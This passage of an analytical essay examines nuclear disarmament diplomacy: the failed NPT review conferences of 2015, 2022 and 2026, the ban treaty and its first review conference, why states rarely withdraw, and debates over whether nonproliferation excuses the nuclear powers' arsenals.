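The 2010 action plan had also promised a conference in 2012 on the Middle East zone, which never took place. In 2015 Arab states demanded a new date, and the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the final draft over its plan for convening the conference. Acheson (2015), in *Uprising*, found that delegates resented the failure to adopt a text less than the fact that three treaty members had blocked it on behalf of Israel, which had never joined the treaty. Most speakers at the close considered the draft unacceptably weak on disarmament anyway.

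In 2022 only Russia objected to the draft, over its references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia, which Russian troops had occupied. That let the other four nuclear powers present themselves as willing to agree, but the draft required little of them. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Outcome Highlights Deficit in Disarmament Diplomacy* reports that all five had privately rejected specific commitments with deadlines. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group mostly of developing countries, had wanted negotiations on a phased programme to eliminate nuclear weapons within a fixed time. LCNP, an American lawyers' group that campaigns for disarmament, lists this among the proposals left out of the draft (LCNP 2022).

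The dispute that ends a conference may not be what prevented progress on disarmament. By the time a dispute over Israel or Ukraine arose, the five nuclear powers had already removed most of what would have constrained them.

### Five drafts in 2026

The president of the 2026 conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, tried to avoid a last-minute crisis by circulating a "zero draft" on 6 May, in the second of four weeks. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy 2026) notes that delegates in 2022 saw nothing comparable until the final week. Viet's draft was short, about thirteen pages, and avoided naming countries where possible.

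Governments responded with many amendments, most of which restated what they had wanted before. Viet issued revisions on 13 and 17 May, then asked delegates to comment paragraph by paragraph. After two full sessions they had not finished the preamble, which was supposed to be the easier part. Elbahtimy, who followed the talks in New York, thinks this method was bound to fail because governments care about different passages and need to trade concessions across the whole text. On 19 May Viet made the negotiations private.

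The third revision came out on 21 May and cut the text by half, from 93 operative paragraphs to 45. A final draft followed at midnight, at the start of the last day. The table shows what happened to some of the main passages on nuclear weapons.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final draft, 22 May |
|---|---|---|
| Promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010 | All remain valid (zero draft) | Recalled, but no longer reaffirmed |
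| American and Russian arsenals | Begin talks on a successor to New START (zero draft); keep to its limits meanwhile (first revision) | No mention of New START |
| First use of nuclear weapons | Adopt policies against it (first revision) | Nothing |
| Risk of nuclear war | Agree on preventive measures, including the lowest feasible levels of alert (second revision) | Voluntary measures |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Maintain it fully at all times (second revision) | Nothing |
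| Humanitarian consequences | Catastrophic after "any use" of nuclear weapons (zero draft) | Catastrophic after "nuclear war" |
| Reports by the five | Each answers questions in an open session, with some collected in advance (third revision) | A private session, in the next review cycle only |

Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, read the change from "any use" to "nuclear war" as implicitly accepting that a government might use a nuclear weapon without catastrophe, provided that no nuclear war followed. Their reading fits the American delegation's suggestion in the debate that not every potential use would have catastrophic humanitarian consequences, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Mexico replied in its closing statement that the evidence for such consequences came from two bombs and thousands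 of tests.

The five nuclear powers disagreed about what to delete. Russia and China wanted the United States to keep to the New START limits. Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026) links the removal of the passage on those limits to the American position that the old two-sided framework was out of date. Russia objected to the wording on human control. The United States and Russia opposed a call for no first use, which has long been China's policy. France and Russia disliked new references to urgency, which they said would "disconnect disarmament efforts from the strategic context".

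Some of the weakening could have happened without coordination. Under consensus, an objection from one nuclear power can sink a paragraph even if the other four could accept it, so the final text keeps only what none of them opposes. But the five also cooperated, as Flatoff and Kimball reported. Kimball went further in the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty* (2026), accusing them of "aggressive diplomatic intimidation tactics" against non-nuclear-weapon states. He was at the conference, but his statement gives no examples, so it is hard to tell whether he meant threats or only hard bargaining.

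Rauf quotes the American closing statement: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty." Canada, a NATO ally that relies on American nuclear protection, rejected that view and asked the nuclear powers to "honour their word".

### The paragraph on Iran

The conference ended in disagreement over a different passage, about Iran. The zero draft criticised Iran by name for its safeguards record and noted grave concern about the attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. Iran objected to the first point and the United States to the second. In his first revision, Viet removed the direct reference to the attacks and supported a diplomatic solution, but Iran still refused to accept any mention of concerns about its nuclear programme.

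The third revision dropped the reference to diplomacy and added that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran, and Iran would not agree. Article II already forbids Iran and every other non-nuclear-weapon state to acquire nuclear weapons, but only while they belong to the treaty. "Never" could be read as denying Iran the option of leaving. Nobody proposed a similar sentence about any other country.

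Viet could have put the draft to the conference and made one side reject it in public, but chose not to. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, calls this one of a president's most formidable powers. Viet said afterwards that no one had blocked consensus because there was no consensus to block. According to the United Nations' record, the American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the final draft and that Iran had held the other members "hostage".

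The United States then tried to have the section on the review process adopted as a separate decision. Japan supported the idea, but Russia, China and Iran opposed it, and China argued that governments could not pick one part out of a package. The session at which the five would have discussed their national reports was dropped along with the rest of the text.

The New Agenda Coalition, now without Sweden, issued a restrained statement through Ireland, saying it had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states because many other states had shown a good deal. During the conference it had objected more sharply that the final draft's emphasis on "strategic risk reduction" had "opened the door for more conditionalities at the will of nuclear-weapon states". The coalition feared that the five would treat a stable relationship among themselves as a precondition for disarmament.

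Opinions differ on how much damage the failure did. Elbahtimy thinks people are consoling themselves when they say the treaty can do without agreed outcomes, because it depends on its members' continued political investment. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026) is more reassuring, noting that the treaty still operates and that most members conscientiously carry it out. The failure did little damage to disarmament in particular, because the five had not kept to even the far stronger text of 2000, and this one would have committed them to very little.

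The European Leadership Network observes that a large majority of non-nuclear-weapon states were prepared to adopt the document, even though it had largely watered down or neglected their priorities, because they wanted to support the treaty. That is a reasonable choice for a government that values the NPT, but it also means that the five nuclear-weapon states can offer almost nothing and still expect most other members to agree.

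### The ban treaty

In the 2010 document the parties expressed deep concern about the humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria followed up with conferences in 2013 and 2014, where doctors and scientists described what a nuclear explosion would do and why no relief service could cope. Many governments concluded that they should stop waiting for the five nuclear powers and write their own treaty outlawing the weapons, as other treaties had outlawed landmines and cluster bombs.

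States without nuclear weapons negotiated a ban under the rules of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained. No nuclear-armed state took part. The treaty took effect in January 2021. It forbids members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, to host another country's, or to help anyone do these things. A nuclear-armed state may join before it has disarmed if it immediately takes its weapons off operational status and destroys them by a deadline agreed with the other members. Article VI sets no such deadline, but the treaty's deadline applies only to nuclear-armed states that choose to join.

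No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) puts the membership at 101 countries, including those that have signed but not yet ratified. Japan, South Korea, Australia and the members of NATO, which rely on American extended deterrence, have also stayed out. Almost all of the treaty's members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT.

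The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they did not intend "to sign, ratify or ever become party to" the treaty. They argued that it ignored the security problems that make deterrence necessary and would do nothing about North Korea. All five also maintain that it conflicts with or weakens the NPT. Rauf describes France as the most aggressive critic. In May 2026 the French delegation said it could not accept even a factual reference to the ban in the conference text, but a brief one survived into the final draft.

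The charge that the ban conflicts with the Non-Proliferation Treaty is weak, because a state can obey both treaties at once and Article VI itself calls for further agreements on disarmament. A better objection is that the ban could divide democratic governments from their voters while having little effect on those of Russia, China and North Korea, where campaigners can do much less. So far it has not had much effect on either group of governments. Some investors have reacted. The Dutch civil service pension fund ABP, for example, said in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons, but governments have kept placing orders with those companies.

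The treaty's first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa presiding. Its members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help people harmed by the use and testing of nuclear weapons, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. In the declaration, they challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on all other states to join, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

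Consensus was easier because no nuclear-armed states attended, and none of their closest allies did. The Arms Control Association, which is sympathetic to the ban, told the delegates that the ban had reinforced the norms against nuclear threats, use and testing but had not put adequate pressure on the nuclear powers. It urged them to press together for more immediate steps, beginning with a freeze on the size of the major arsenals. The same governments have requested most of these steps at NPT conferences for years, but they have seldom coordinated the requests in their direct dealings with Washington, Moscow and Beijing.

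### Why almost nobody threatens to leave

The most drastic form of pressure is withdrawal under Article X. In 1967 Canada's delegate expected some states to withdraw if the nuclear powers kept adding to their stockpiles. The nuclear powers did so, but no state has ever left over Article VI. North Korea, the only state to announce a withdrawal, blamed American hostility. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, notes that no state has defected since and sees a greater risk that the treaty will fade into irrelevance.

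Mexico could gain little by threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the United States would not scrap its missiles to keep it in. If Mexico did leave, it would alarm its neighbours, put its supply of nuclear fuel at risk and invite suspicion that it wanted a bomb. It would also still be bound not to acquire nuclear weapons, both by the ban treaty and by the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which prohibits them throughout Latin America and the Caribbean. Similar regional treaties cover Africa, Southeast Asia, Central Asia and the South Pacific.

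Like Mexico, the governments that care most about disarmament have typically renounced nuclear weapons so thoroughly that they cannot plausibly threaten to build any. The states that could build them quickly, such as Japan, South Korea and Germany, have American protection and do not want to lose it. If one of them left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would more likely be because it had stopped trusting that protection than because the United States had failed to disarm.

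A mass withdrawal from the NPT would be harder to ignore. In *Ditch the NPT* (2021), the political scientists Joelien Pretorius and Tom Sauer argued that non-nuclear-weapon states should leave the treaty, which in their view legitimises the five, and rely on the ban instead. But a state that did so would give up its claim on the five under Article VI, and they would owe it nothing under the ban. It would also lose the promises of neighbours that belong only to the NPT. Each state would therefore prefer the others to leave first, or hope that threatening to leave was enough.

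Leaving the treaty could also be irreversible in practice. Sethi and Samudra believe that governments could not rebuild a treaty of this scope today, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, says much the same.

Some states have withheld cooperation in ways that hurt them less. Egypt walked out of a preparatory meeting in 2013 in protest at the lack of progress on a Middle East zone. Brazil has declined to accept the Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections, and its 2008 defence strategy said it would take on no further obligations until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament. Refusing does Brazil little harm and at least ties new concessions to old promises. Its weakness is that stricter inspections also benefit Argentina and other non-nuclear-weapon states, while the five can wait.

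Other governments are paying less attention. The European Leadership Network reports that many delegations in 2026 were smaller and less senior than before, and that only four countries sent a minister to give their opening statement. A small foreign ministry may reasonably decide that its diplomats have more useful work to do than negotiate for a month over a text that will probably fail, though the five would be unlikely to object to facing fewer critics.

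## Whether nonproliferation became a reason to keep the weapons

According to the strong form of the monopoly charge, the campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons has given the five nuclear-weapon states a lasting reason to keep theirs. The argument has three steps:

1. The five will disarm only when no other state might secretly build a bomb.
2. Nuclear materials and expertise are so widespread that some state always might, so the promised disarmament never falls due.
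3. Without the fear of new nuclear states, the five would have disarmed much further.

If the first two steps are true, the five will always have an excuse to keep their weapons. Nonproliferation causes them to keep the weapons only if the third step is also true, and critics have generally done much less to prove that step than the first two.

### The critics' versions

India set off five nuclear devices in May 1998. That autumn, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests in the Foreign Affairs article *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). He blamed the 1995 decision to make the NPT permanent. Until then, he argued, India could live with being able to build nuclear weapons without openly having any. In his view, the extension legitimised five arsenals for good, since nobody could realistically amend the treaty.

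Singh also observed that most of the world already relied on somebody's nuclear weapons. American protection covered the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia, and what he called a club of nuclear powers and their partners stretched from Vancouver to Vladivostok. This left out only Africa and southern Asia. If deterrence worked in the West, he asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?"

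That is a hard question for anyone who believes that Western arsenals keep the peace. The essay is less convincing as an explanation of India's tests. India had exploded its first device 21 years before the treaty's extension, and Singh complains at length about Chinese help for Pakistan's weapons programme. A critic of the tests replied in Himal Southasian that India was safer in 1998 than it had been ten years earlier, and that India called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent" in its own stated doctrine. Singh also does not try to show that the five would have disarmed if the treaty had lapsed.

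In *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), the political scientists Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka use the title phrase for the government agencies, campaign groups, think tanks and university programmes that work against the spread of nuclear weapons, largely with money from Western governments and foundations. In 1995 these organisations could have demanded serious disarmament as a condition of renewing the treaty. Craig and Ruzicka argue that the organisations would have lost their funding if they had, so they supported making the treaty permanent and concentrated on more achievable tasks, such as securing loose nuclear material. This required no conspiracy, because the experts best placed to hold the five to their promise had professional reasons not to press too hard.

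There is some evidence for the influence of money. For *No Such Thing as a Free Donation?* (2022), Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas interviewed people from foreign-policy think tanks that had accepted money from nuclear-armed governments or arms companies, and heard accounts of self-censorship. But people in the field are less docile than Craig and Ruzicka imply. Kimball, who runs the foundation-funded Arms Control Association, wrote in June 2026 that none of the five could credibly claim to comply with Article VI.

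Craig and Ruzicka's essay also contains a serious problem for the charge. They do not think the nuclear powers could disarm completely, even with the best intentions. As the number of holders fell to four, three or two, each would fear that another was about to hide a few missiles. They think only a world government could solve this. If they are right, the experts have misled the public about how hard disarmament is, but the five nuclear powers would have kept their weapons anyway.

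Their other main claim has held up better. They argued that permanent suspicion of new bomb programmes gives strong states a permanent justification for war, and predicted more wars like the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 fit that prediction well.

Other scholars have studied how the inequality arose and why so many governments accept it. Shane Maddock argues in *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010) that American officials wanted to preserve their country's nuclear supremacy and divided other nations, often along racial lines, into those they could trust with the bomb and those they considered too immature or irrational. Nick Ritchie's *A Hegemonic Nuclear Order* (2019) describes a system that weaker states help maintain because stronger states have presented their own interests as everyone's. Egeland's *The Ideology of Nuclear Order* (2021) adds that describing the order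 as well managed and headed toward eventual abolition makes the present distribution of weapons easier to accept.

Judging by these accounts, nonproliferation has plausibly made it politically easier to keep nuclear weapons, but they do not show how much the political difficulty ever mattered to the governments concerned. A policy adopted for selfish reasons can also do other people a lot of good.

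### "As long as nuclear weapons exist"

NATO allies issued the *North Atlantic Council statement on the occasion of the 11th review conference* (2026) on 21 April, a week before the conference. It repeats their familiar position that "as long as nuclear weapons exist, NATO will remain a nuclear alliance." It also supports the verifiable elimination of nuclear weapons worldwide, on the principle of "undiminished security for all".

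Any nuclear-armed state could adopt the same formula, and if all nine did, none would ever disarm first. A government could still adopt it sincerely, because it can want everyone to disarm together and yet refuse to disarm alone. But the formula has little to do with nonproliferation. Russia's arsenal alone satisfies it, whether or not a tenth country is building a bomb. New nuclear states would become the main worry only if the existing holders had almost finished disarming and feared that somebody else might take their place.

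### Protecting allies so that they do not build their own

Extended deterrence provides a nonproliferation argument for keeping nuclear weapons, because an ally that can rely on American warheads has less need of its own. Boris Ruge, a NATO assistant secretary general, told the review conference on 30 April 2026 that extended deterrence had made a key contribution to preventing proliferation (NATO, 2026). If he is right, unilateral American disarmament might lead several more states to acquire nuclear weapons.

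History gives him some support. West Germany and Japan, which both had the industry to build a bomb, sought American nuclear guarantees while negotiating the NPT. Washington also used its protection as leverage. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (1987), Nye, a Harvard political scientist who ran nonproliferation policy under President Carter, said the Americans had persuaded South Korea that it could not have both their guarantee and a bomb, and had given Taiwan a similar warning. He thought that in the long run alliances and guarantees did more than anything else to slow proliferation.

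The nuclear part of a guarantee may not be the part that reassures, however. In a review included in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Hal Brands wonders how much of the restraint in West Germany and South Korea came from the promise and how much from the American troops stationed there. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, thinks the troops reassure more, because an attack on Japan would kill Americans, which makes it easier to believe that the United States would fight. He opposed bringing nuclear weapons back to South Korea and wanted to reduce the nuclear part of such guarantees wherever possible.

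Experience in Europe suggests that extended deterrence requires far smaller nuclear forces than those of the Cold War. In its statement to the conference, NATO (2026) put the reduction in nuclear weapons in Europe at around 90 per cent, and no ally has built a bomb in response. Rauf estimates that about 100 American bombs remain, in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. The United States also backs its promise to defend its allies with missiles at sea and at home.

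The American government nevertheless used its commitments to allies in 2026 as an argument against limits. In a record of the Conference on Disarmament (2026), the United States said it had let New START expire partly because the treaty's structure no longer allowed it to keep its commitments both to its own people and to its allies. This is an unusually direct case of a government citing a tool of nonproliferation as a reason not to limit its arsenal. But the American delegation put more weight on China's build-up and on Russian weapons that the treaty did not cover.

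Many non-aligned states reject the whole argument. They say they gave up nuclear weapons without the condition that the great powers first feel secure enough to disarm, so the great powers cannot add it afterwards. Iran and others also claim that NATO's nuclear sharing, in which allied pilots train to drop American bombs, breaches Articles I and II. Ruge replied that the arrangements are older than the treaty and that its negotiators knew about them.

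The non-aligned states' political objection is stronger than their legal one. When NATO credits nuclear weapons with keeping Germany safe, it supports Singh's case that an unprotected country should have them too. At the 2026 conference, Mexico objected even to calls for more dialogue among the nuclear powers, because such calls might "idealise a supposed stability predicated on nuclear weapons".

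The argument applies mainly to the United States. China offers no ally a comparable nuclear guarantee, so it cannot justify its arsenal this way.

### Waiting for a safer world

In April 2018 the United States submitted a working paper on the conditions that would make nuclear disarmament possible. The paper grew into a programme called Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, led by Christopher Ford, the official who had earlier argued for a narrow reading of Article VI. Representatives of about forty countries met in Washington in July 2019. They agreed to discuss how to reduce states' incentives to have nuclear weapons, how to strengthen nonproliferation and build confidence in disarmament, and how to make war less likely in the meantime.

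The programme recognised that governments keep nuclear weapons out of fear, and that reducing the number of warheads does not remove the fear. Campaigners for disarmament sometimes overlook this. The deepest cuts in history followed a political change, the end of the Cold War.

But a condition is useful to the other side only if both sides can tell when it has been met. The American programme set no thresholds, appointed nobody to judge progress, and committed the nuclear powers to no specific cuts in return. Some of the conditions also depend on the nuclear powers' own behaviour, so China can wait for the United States to become less threatening while the United States waits for China to do the same.

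American officials still cite conditions for disarmament, though they now talk more about rivals. In the *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* on 1 May 2026, Yeaw (2026) called for agreements "fit for purpose in the current security environment" that would include both Russia and China. He said the American programme, unlike Russia's and China's, was mostly replacing ageing systems.

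Two days earlier, Yeaw had stressed the duty to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. He told the conference to "hold violators to account" and noted that the IAEA had found Iran in noncompliance twice in twenty years. According to Rauf, Britain and France also described the risk of proliferation as the treaty's main challenge.

Stopping more states from getting nuclear weapons is a legitimate aim, but it does not require having such weapons. Export controls and inspections do not depend on them, and the United States and Israel bombed Iran's enrichment plants with conventional weapons. A nuclear arsenal might deter a new nuclear state once it had a bomb, but that is the ordinary case for deterrence and applies equally to old rivals. Stopping proliferation is therefore a weak reason to keep an arsenal, though governments can use it to turn discussion away from their own disarmament.

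### The defence of an unequal treaty

Officials usually present the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states as temporary and regrettable. In an essay for the Hudson Institute, Ford mocked the American and British governments for seeming to agree that it was unfair and then promising, out of guilt, to get rid of the weapons. He has a point about consistency, since a government that thinks the inequality is justified should be able to say why.

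Nye defended unequal possession of nuclear weapons in an essay called *The Logic of Inequality* (1985) and in later work. In the Taipei Times (2005), he argued that impartial people could accept it if the holders kept the weapons only for self-defence, took special care to avoid using them, helped preserve the independence of all states, and reduced their arsenals as political conditions allowed. He thought the NPT came close to meeting these conditions.

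Nye's main reason was that a new nuclear state imposes risks on others. A weapon may go off by accident, thieves may steal nuclear material, or a neighbour may decide that it needs a bomb too, as Pakistan did after India. Other countries are entitled to refuse those risks, whatever the new nuclear state thinks of them. In *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?*, one of his last columns, published in The Jordan Times, Nye wrote that most states accept some inequality because the alternative, "anarchic equality", is more dangerous.

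This is a good argument against a tenth nuclear state. It defends the five only if its conditions hold, and several of those now look doubtful. One condition is preserving the independence of all states, but Russia has used nuclear threats to discourage other countries from helping Ukraine. Nye also told the nuclear powers to avoid new programmes that suggested they might use the weapons, yet the United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for its submarines.

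He also conceded in 2023 that the United States should have promised in the 1990s, when tensions were lower, never to use nuclear weapons first. Now, he wrote, it had to consider how its allies would react. So Washington did not take a significant step when political conditions allowed it, and those conditions then got worse.

Harries defends the treaty, even though he calls its division of countries into two classes inherently unjust, because he thinks further proliferation would be much worse for most countries most of the time. This explains why those countries stay in the treaty, but it does not mean that they have accepted permanent inequality. Harries reads Article VI as a statement that the inequality was meant to be temporary. A scholar quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus called the five nuclear powers' possession of the weapons a "temporary trust".

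In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman accept much of the critics' picture but draw a more favourable conclusion from it. They argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded like members of a cartel. Each had seen an ally become harder to manage after acquiring the bomb (France for the United States, China for the Soviet Union), and they agreed to force some other states to go without it. Forcing every state would have been too burdensome, so the arrangement worked only because most states complied voluntarily.

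Those states had a reason to comply, since a government can more easily do without the bomb if it expects the great powers to stop its rivals from getting one too. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory against data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke it. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, who reviewed their work in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, thinks Coe and Vaynman pay too little attention to Soviet fears of a West German bomb and to the superpowers' wider need to stabilise Europe.

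If Coe and Vaynman are broadly right, a selfish arrangement gave other states something they wanted, but it may not continue to do so. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition among the United States, Russia and China is eroding the cooperation the regime depended on. Non-nuclear-weapon states could then get much less protection from the regime while its inequality remains.

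### Cause or pretext

A pretext is a stated reason that could disappear without changing what anybody does. If every other country had lost interest in nuclear weapons in 1970, the United States and the Soviet Union would still have had thousands of warheads aimed at each other and would almost certainly have kept them.

The three largest nuclear powers still blame one another. The American speeches at the 2026 conference began with China and Russia and came to Iran later. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Has Been Central to the NPT Since the Beginning* reports that in February Yeaw, in remarks mainly about China, insisted that all five nuclear powers had the same duty to negotiate, however small their arsenals.

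The timing of the cuts also counts against the strong charge. In the 1990s inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, North Korea threatened to leave the treaty, and India and Pakistan tested bombs. Fear of proliferation had rarely been greater, yet in the same decade Washington and Moscow reduced their arsenals faster than ever. If that fear had been the main reason the arsenals stayed large, the cuts should have slowed.

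The four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty also keep their weapons, without claiming any special responsibility for nonproliferation. India is the most awkward example for Singh, because in the essay that denounced the five, he defended India's new arsenal much as most of them defend theirs. He called it a means of self-defence and said that India still wanted all countries to eliminate nuclear weapons.

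The historian Francis Gavin, however, argues in one of the articles that Maddux and Macdonald's forum reviews that preventing proliferation was a central aim of American strategy. He thinks this aim helps explain why the United States pursued nuclear superiority even after both superpowers could destroy each other, and why it kept its alliances after the Cold War. If so, nonproliferation helped to enlarge American nuclear forces as well as excuse them. Nuti objects that when nonproliferation clashed with the wider contest with Moscow, the contest came first. Brands gives the example of Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, who said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

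The fear of new nuclear states became more prominent after the Soviet Union collapsed. A review of American nuclear policy, completed at the end of 2001 and later leaked, discussed possible nuclear strikes on countries such as Iraq, Iran and Libya. Officials wanted a warhead that could destroy deeply buried bunkers, but Congress refused to pay for it, and the administration gave up the project in 2005. In December 2006 the British government proposed replacing its missile submarines, partly because new nuclear states might threaten Britain in later decades. It also said a major nuclear threat could return, though it had no obvious enemy to name at the time.

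This change of reasons is suspicious. The stated reason for keeping the arsenals was the Soviet Union in the 1980s and so-called rogue states in the 2000s, and now it is China and Russia. If a policy survives the loss of each reason given for it, perhaps none of those reasons was necessary. An honest government might answer that it keeps nuclear weapons as insurance against threats it cannot foresee, so the threats it names will change. But insurance against unforeseeable threats has no natural end, which makes it hard to reconcile with a promise to disarm.

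Better evidence would be a deep cut that a government planned and then dropped because another state had acquired nuclear weapons. Such a case would prove the strong charge. In the best-known recent case, the obstacle was Russia rather than a new nuclear state. In June 2013 President Obama announced that the United States could safely cut its deployed strategic warheads by up to a third, but he wanted Russia to do the same. Russia was not interested, and the cut never happened.

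A case from 2016 is more favourable to the critics. Obama considered promising that the United States would never use nuclear weapons first, but several of his senior advisers opposed the idea. John Kerry, the secretary of state, reportedly argued that the promise would unsettle Japan and might tempt it to build a bomb. Fear of proliferation was one reason for rejecting a limit on American nuclear policy, although the promise would not have removed any warheads.

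The nuclear powers could also provide evidence by announcing in advance which cuts they would make if a particular danger passed. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003 and Iran accepted strict limits in 2015, but none of the five offered a reduction in return. This suggests that success against proliferation will not bring disarmament by itself, whatever the official conditions imply. It does not prove bad faith, since neither country was the main reason for anyone's arsenal.

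So the strong charge doesn't explain the large arsenals, which rivalry accounts for well enough. It does better at explaining the refusal to go to zero. A government with a few hundred warheads can always say it must keep them in case another country builds a bomb, and no success in preventing proliferation will prove it wrong. Britain has about 225 warheads, and in 2006 its government gave the possible emergence of new nuclear states as one of its reasons for keeping an arsenal.

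## Whether failure to disarm leads other states to seek the bomb

Britain has said that it keeps nuclear weapons partly in case new countries build them. Many supporters of disarmament warn instead that new countries will build them because the five nuclear-weapon states have kept theirs. If they are right, failing to disarm has a drawback for the five themselves.

### Forecasts and outcomes

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to Asterisk, he was drawing on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who had made a more careful forecast. McNamara named eight countries that might acquire the weapons by 1973 (China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel) and thought many more could follow as costs fell. Four of the eight built a bomb, although India did so in 1974 and South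 Africa several years after the 1973 date. Pakistan and North Korea are the only other countries to have built one since.

In the year after India's 1974 test, the CIA named ten more potential nuclear states. The number of nuclear-armed states has hardly changed since. Scheinman (2021) observes that it was the same as thirty years earlier, because South Africa had given up its nuclear weapons and North Korea had acquired them.

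Early forecasters mostly assumed that a state able to build a bomb would build one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation, but he had very few cases to go on. *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010) finds a similar weakness in more recent predictions of a chain reaction of proliferation, which make little use of research on why states have given up nuclear weapons.

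The five nuclear powers' combined arsenal nearly doubled between 1968 and 1986, yet very few other countries acquired nuclear weapons in those years. This counts against the view that large arsenals spread the bomb. Alva Myrdal, who had led Sweden's delegation in the treaty talks, wrote in 1976 that a great many nations were giving up hope of stopping the spread. Her forecast was wrong, though she may have been right about the mood. The record does not settle the matter, because the disarmament pledge may have helped persuade states to join the treaty.

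### How a broken pledge might spread the bomb

*Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (Knopf, 2012) analyses the arguments for and against the linkage hypothesis, the claim that progress on disarmament makes other states more willing to support nonproliferation. Knopf's summary of that work, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* (Belfer Center, 2013), distinguishes direct from indirect links. A link is direct when the nuclear powers' weapons or policies lead another state to want its own bomb. It is indirect when states disappointed by the lack of progress on disarmament stop helping to enforce the treaty, which makes it easier for someone else to build one.

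The most obvious direct way that failure to disarm could lead other states to seek the bomb is by making them insecure. Knopf gives the example of India, whose leaders have often cited China's weapons. Japan also reacted to China's first test, in 1964. In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, Kaplow (2014) recounts that secret Japanese commissions looked into building a bomb until the early 1970s, and that officials warned the United States that a Chinese build-up or more Indian tests could push Japan to acquire one.

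But these governments were reacting to a neighbour's weapons rather than a broken promise. China joined the treaty only in 1992, long after India exploded its first device, so India had no Chinese pledge to resent at the time. A state that fears a nuclear-armed neighbour would be just as afraid if Article VI did not exist. These cases suggest that disarmament would have removed one of the main reasons for building a bomb. They are much weaker evidence of the effect of cutting an arsenal from 30,000 warheads to 5,000.

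Failure to disarm may also lead other states to seek the bomb for prestige. If the most powerful countries insist on keeping nuclear weapons, others may see the weapons as a mark of rank, and politicians who want a bomb can ask voters why their own country should do without one. Prestige probably mattered to France and India, but it is hard to separate from security because governments usually prefer to talk about threats.

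Knopf thinks the most potent reason to expect a link is resentment of unfair treatment. In a standard laboratory experiment, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the offer. If the second person rejects it, neither gets anything. Many people reject a small share even though this costs them money. Knopf expects some governments to behave similarly. They may refuse new inspections or withhold help with enforcement because the five have not kept their pledge to disarm, even if more nuclear states would leave them worse off. Brazil's refusal to accept the Additional Protocol is the clearest example, though it has not led Brazil to build a bomb.

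A US congressional commission drew a similar distinction in 2009. According to Reif (2013), its members, who included some prominent conservatives, doubted that unilateral American cuts would have any positive effect on countries like North Korea and Iran. But they warned that other nations might show less restraint, or give less support to nonproliferation, if the nuclear powers took no further steps.

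Some critics expect disarmament to lead more states to seek the bomb, because American allies would doubt extended deterrence and want nuclear weapons of their own. Knopf led a research project on security guarantees and found that allies tend not to focus on the size of the American arsenal. They judge a guarantee by the quality of their relationship with Washington, the extent of defence cooperation and whether the Americans consult them.

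Knopf concludes that commitment to disarmament would help nonproliferation, but probably only modestly. He reasons partly that the arguments on each side show the limits of the other's, so "no linkage" cannot be true everywhere and some linkage probably exists. But a link could exist in this sense without ever having changed a government's decision about the bomb.

### Testing the effect of the American arsenal

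Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, tested the claim statistically. He compared the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 with whether other countries explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether they gave sensitive nuclear help to states without the bomb, and how they voted on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council. After accounting for other security, economic and political influences, he found no evidence that the size of the arsenal was related to any of these outcomes. The result held when he measured the arsenal differently and when he looked at only part of the data.

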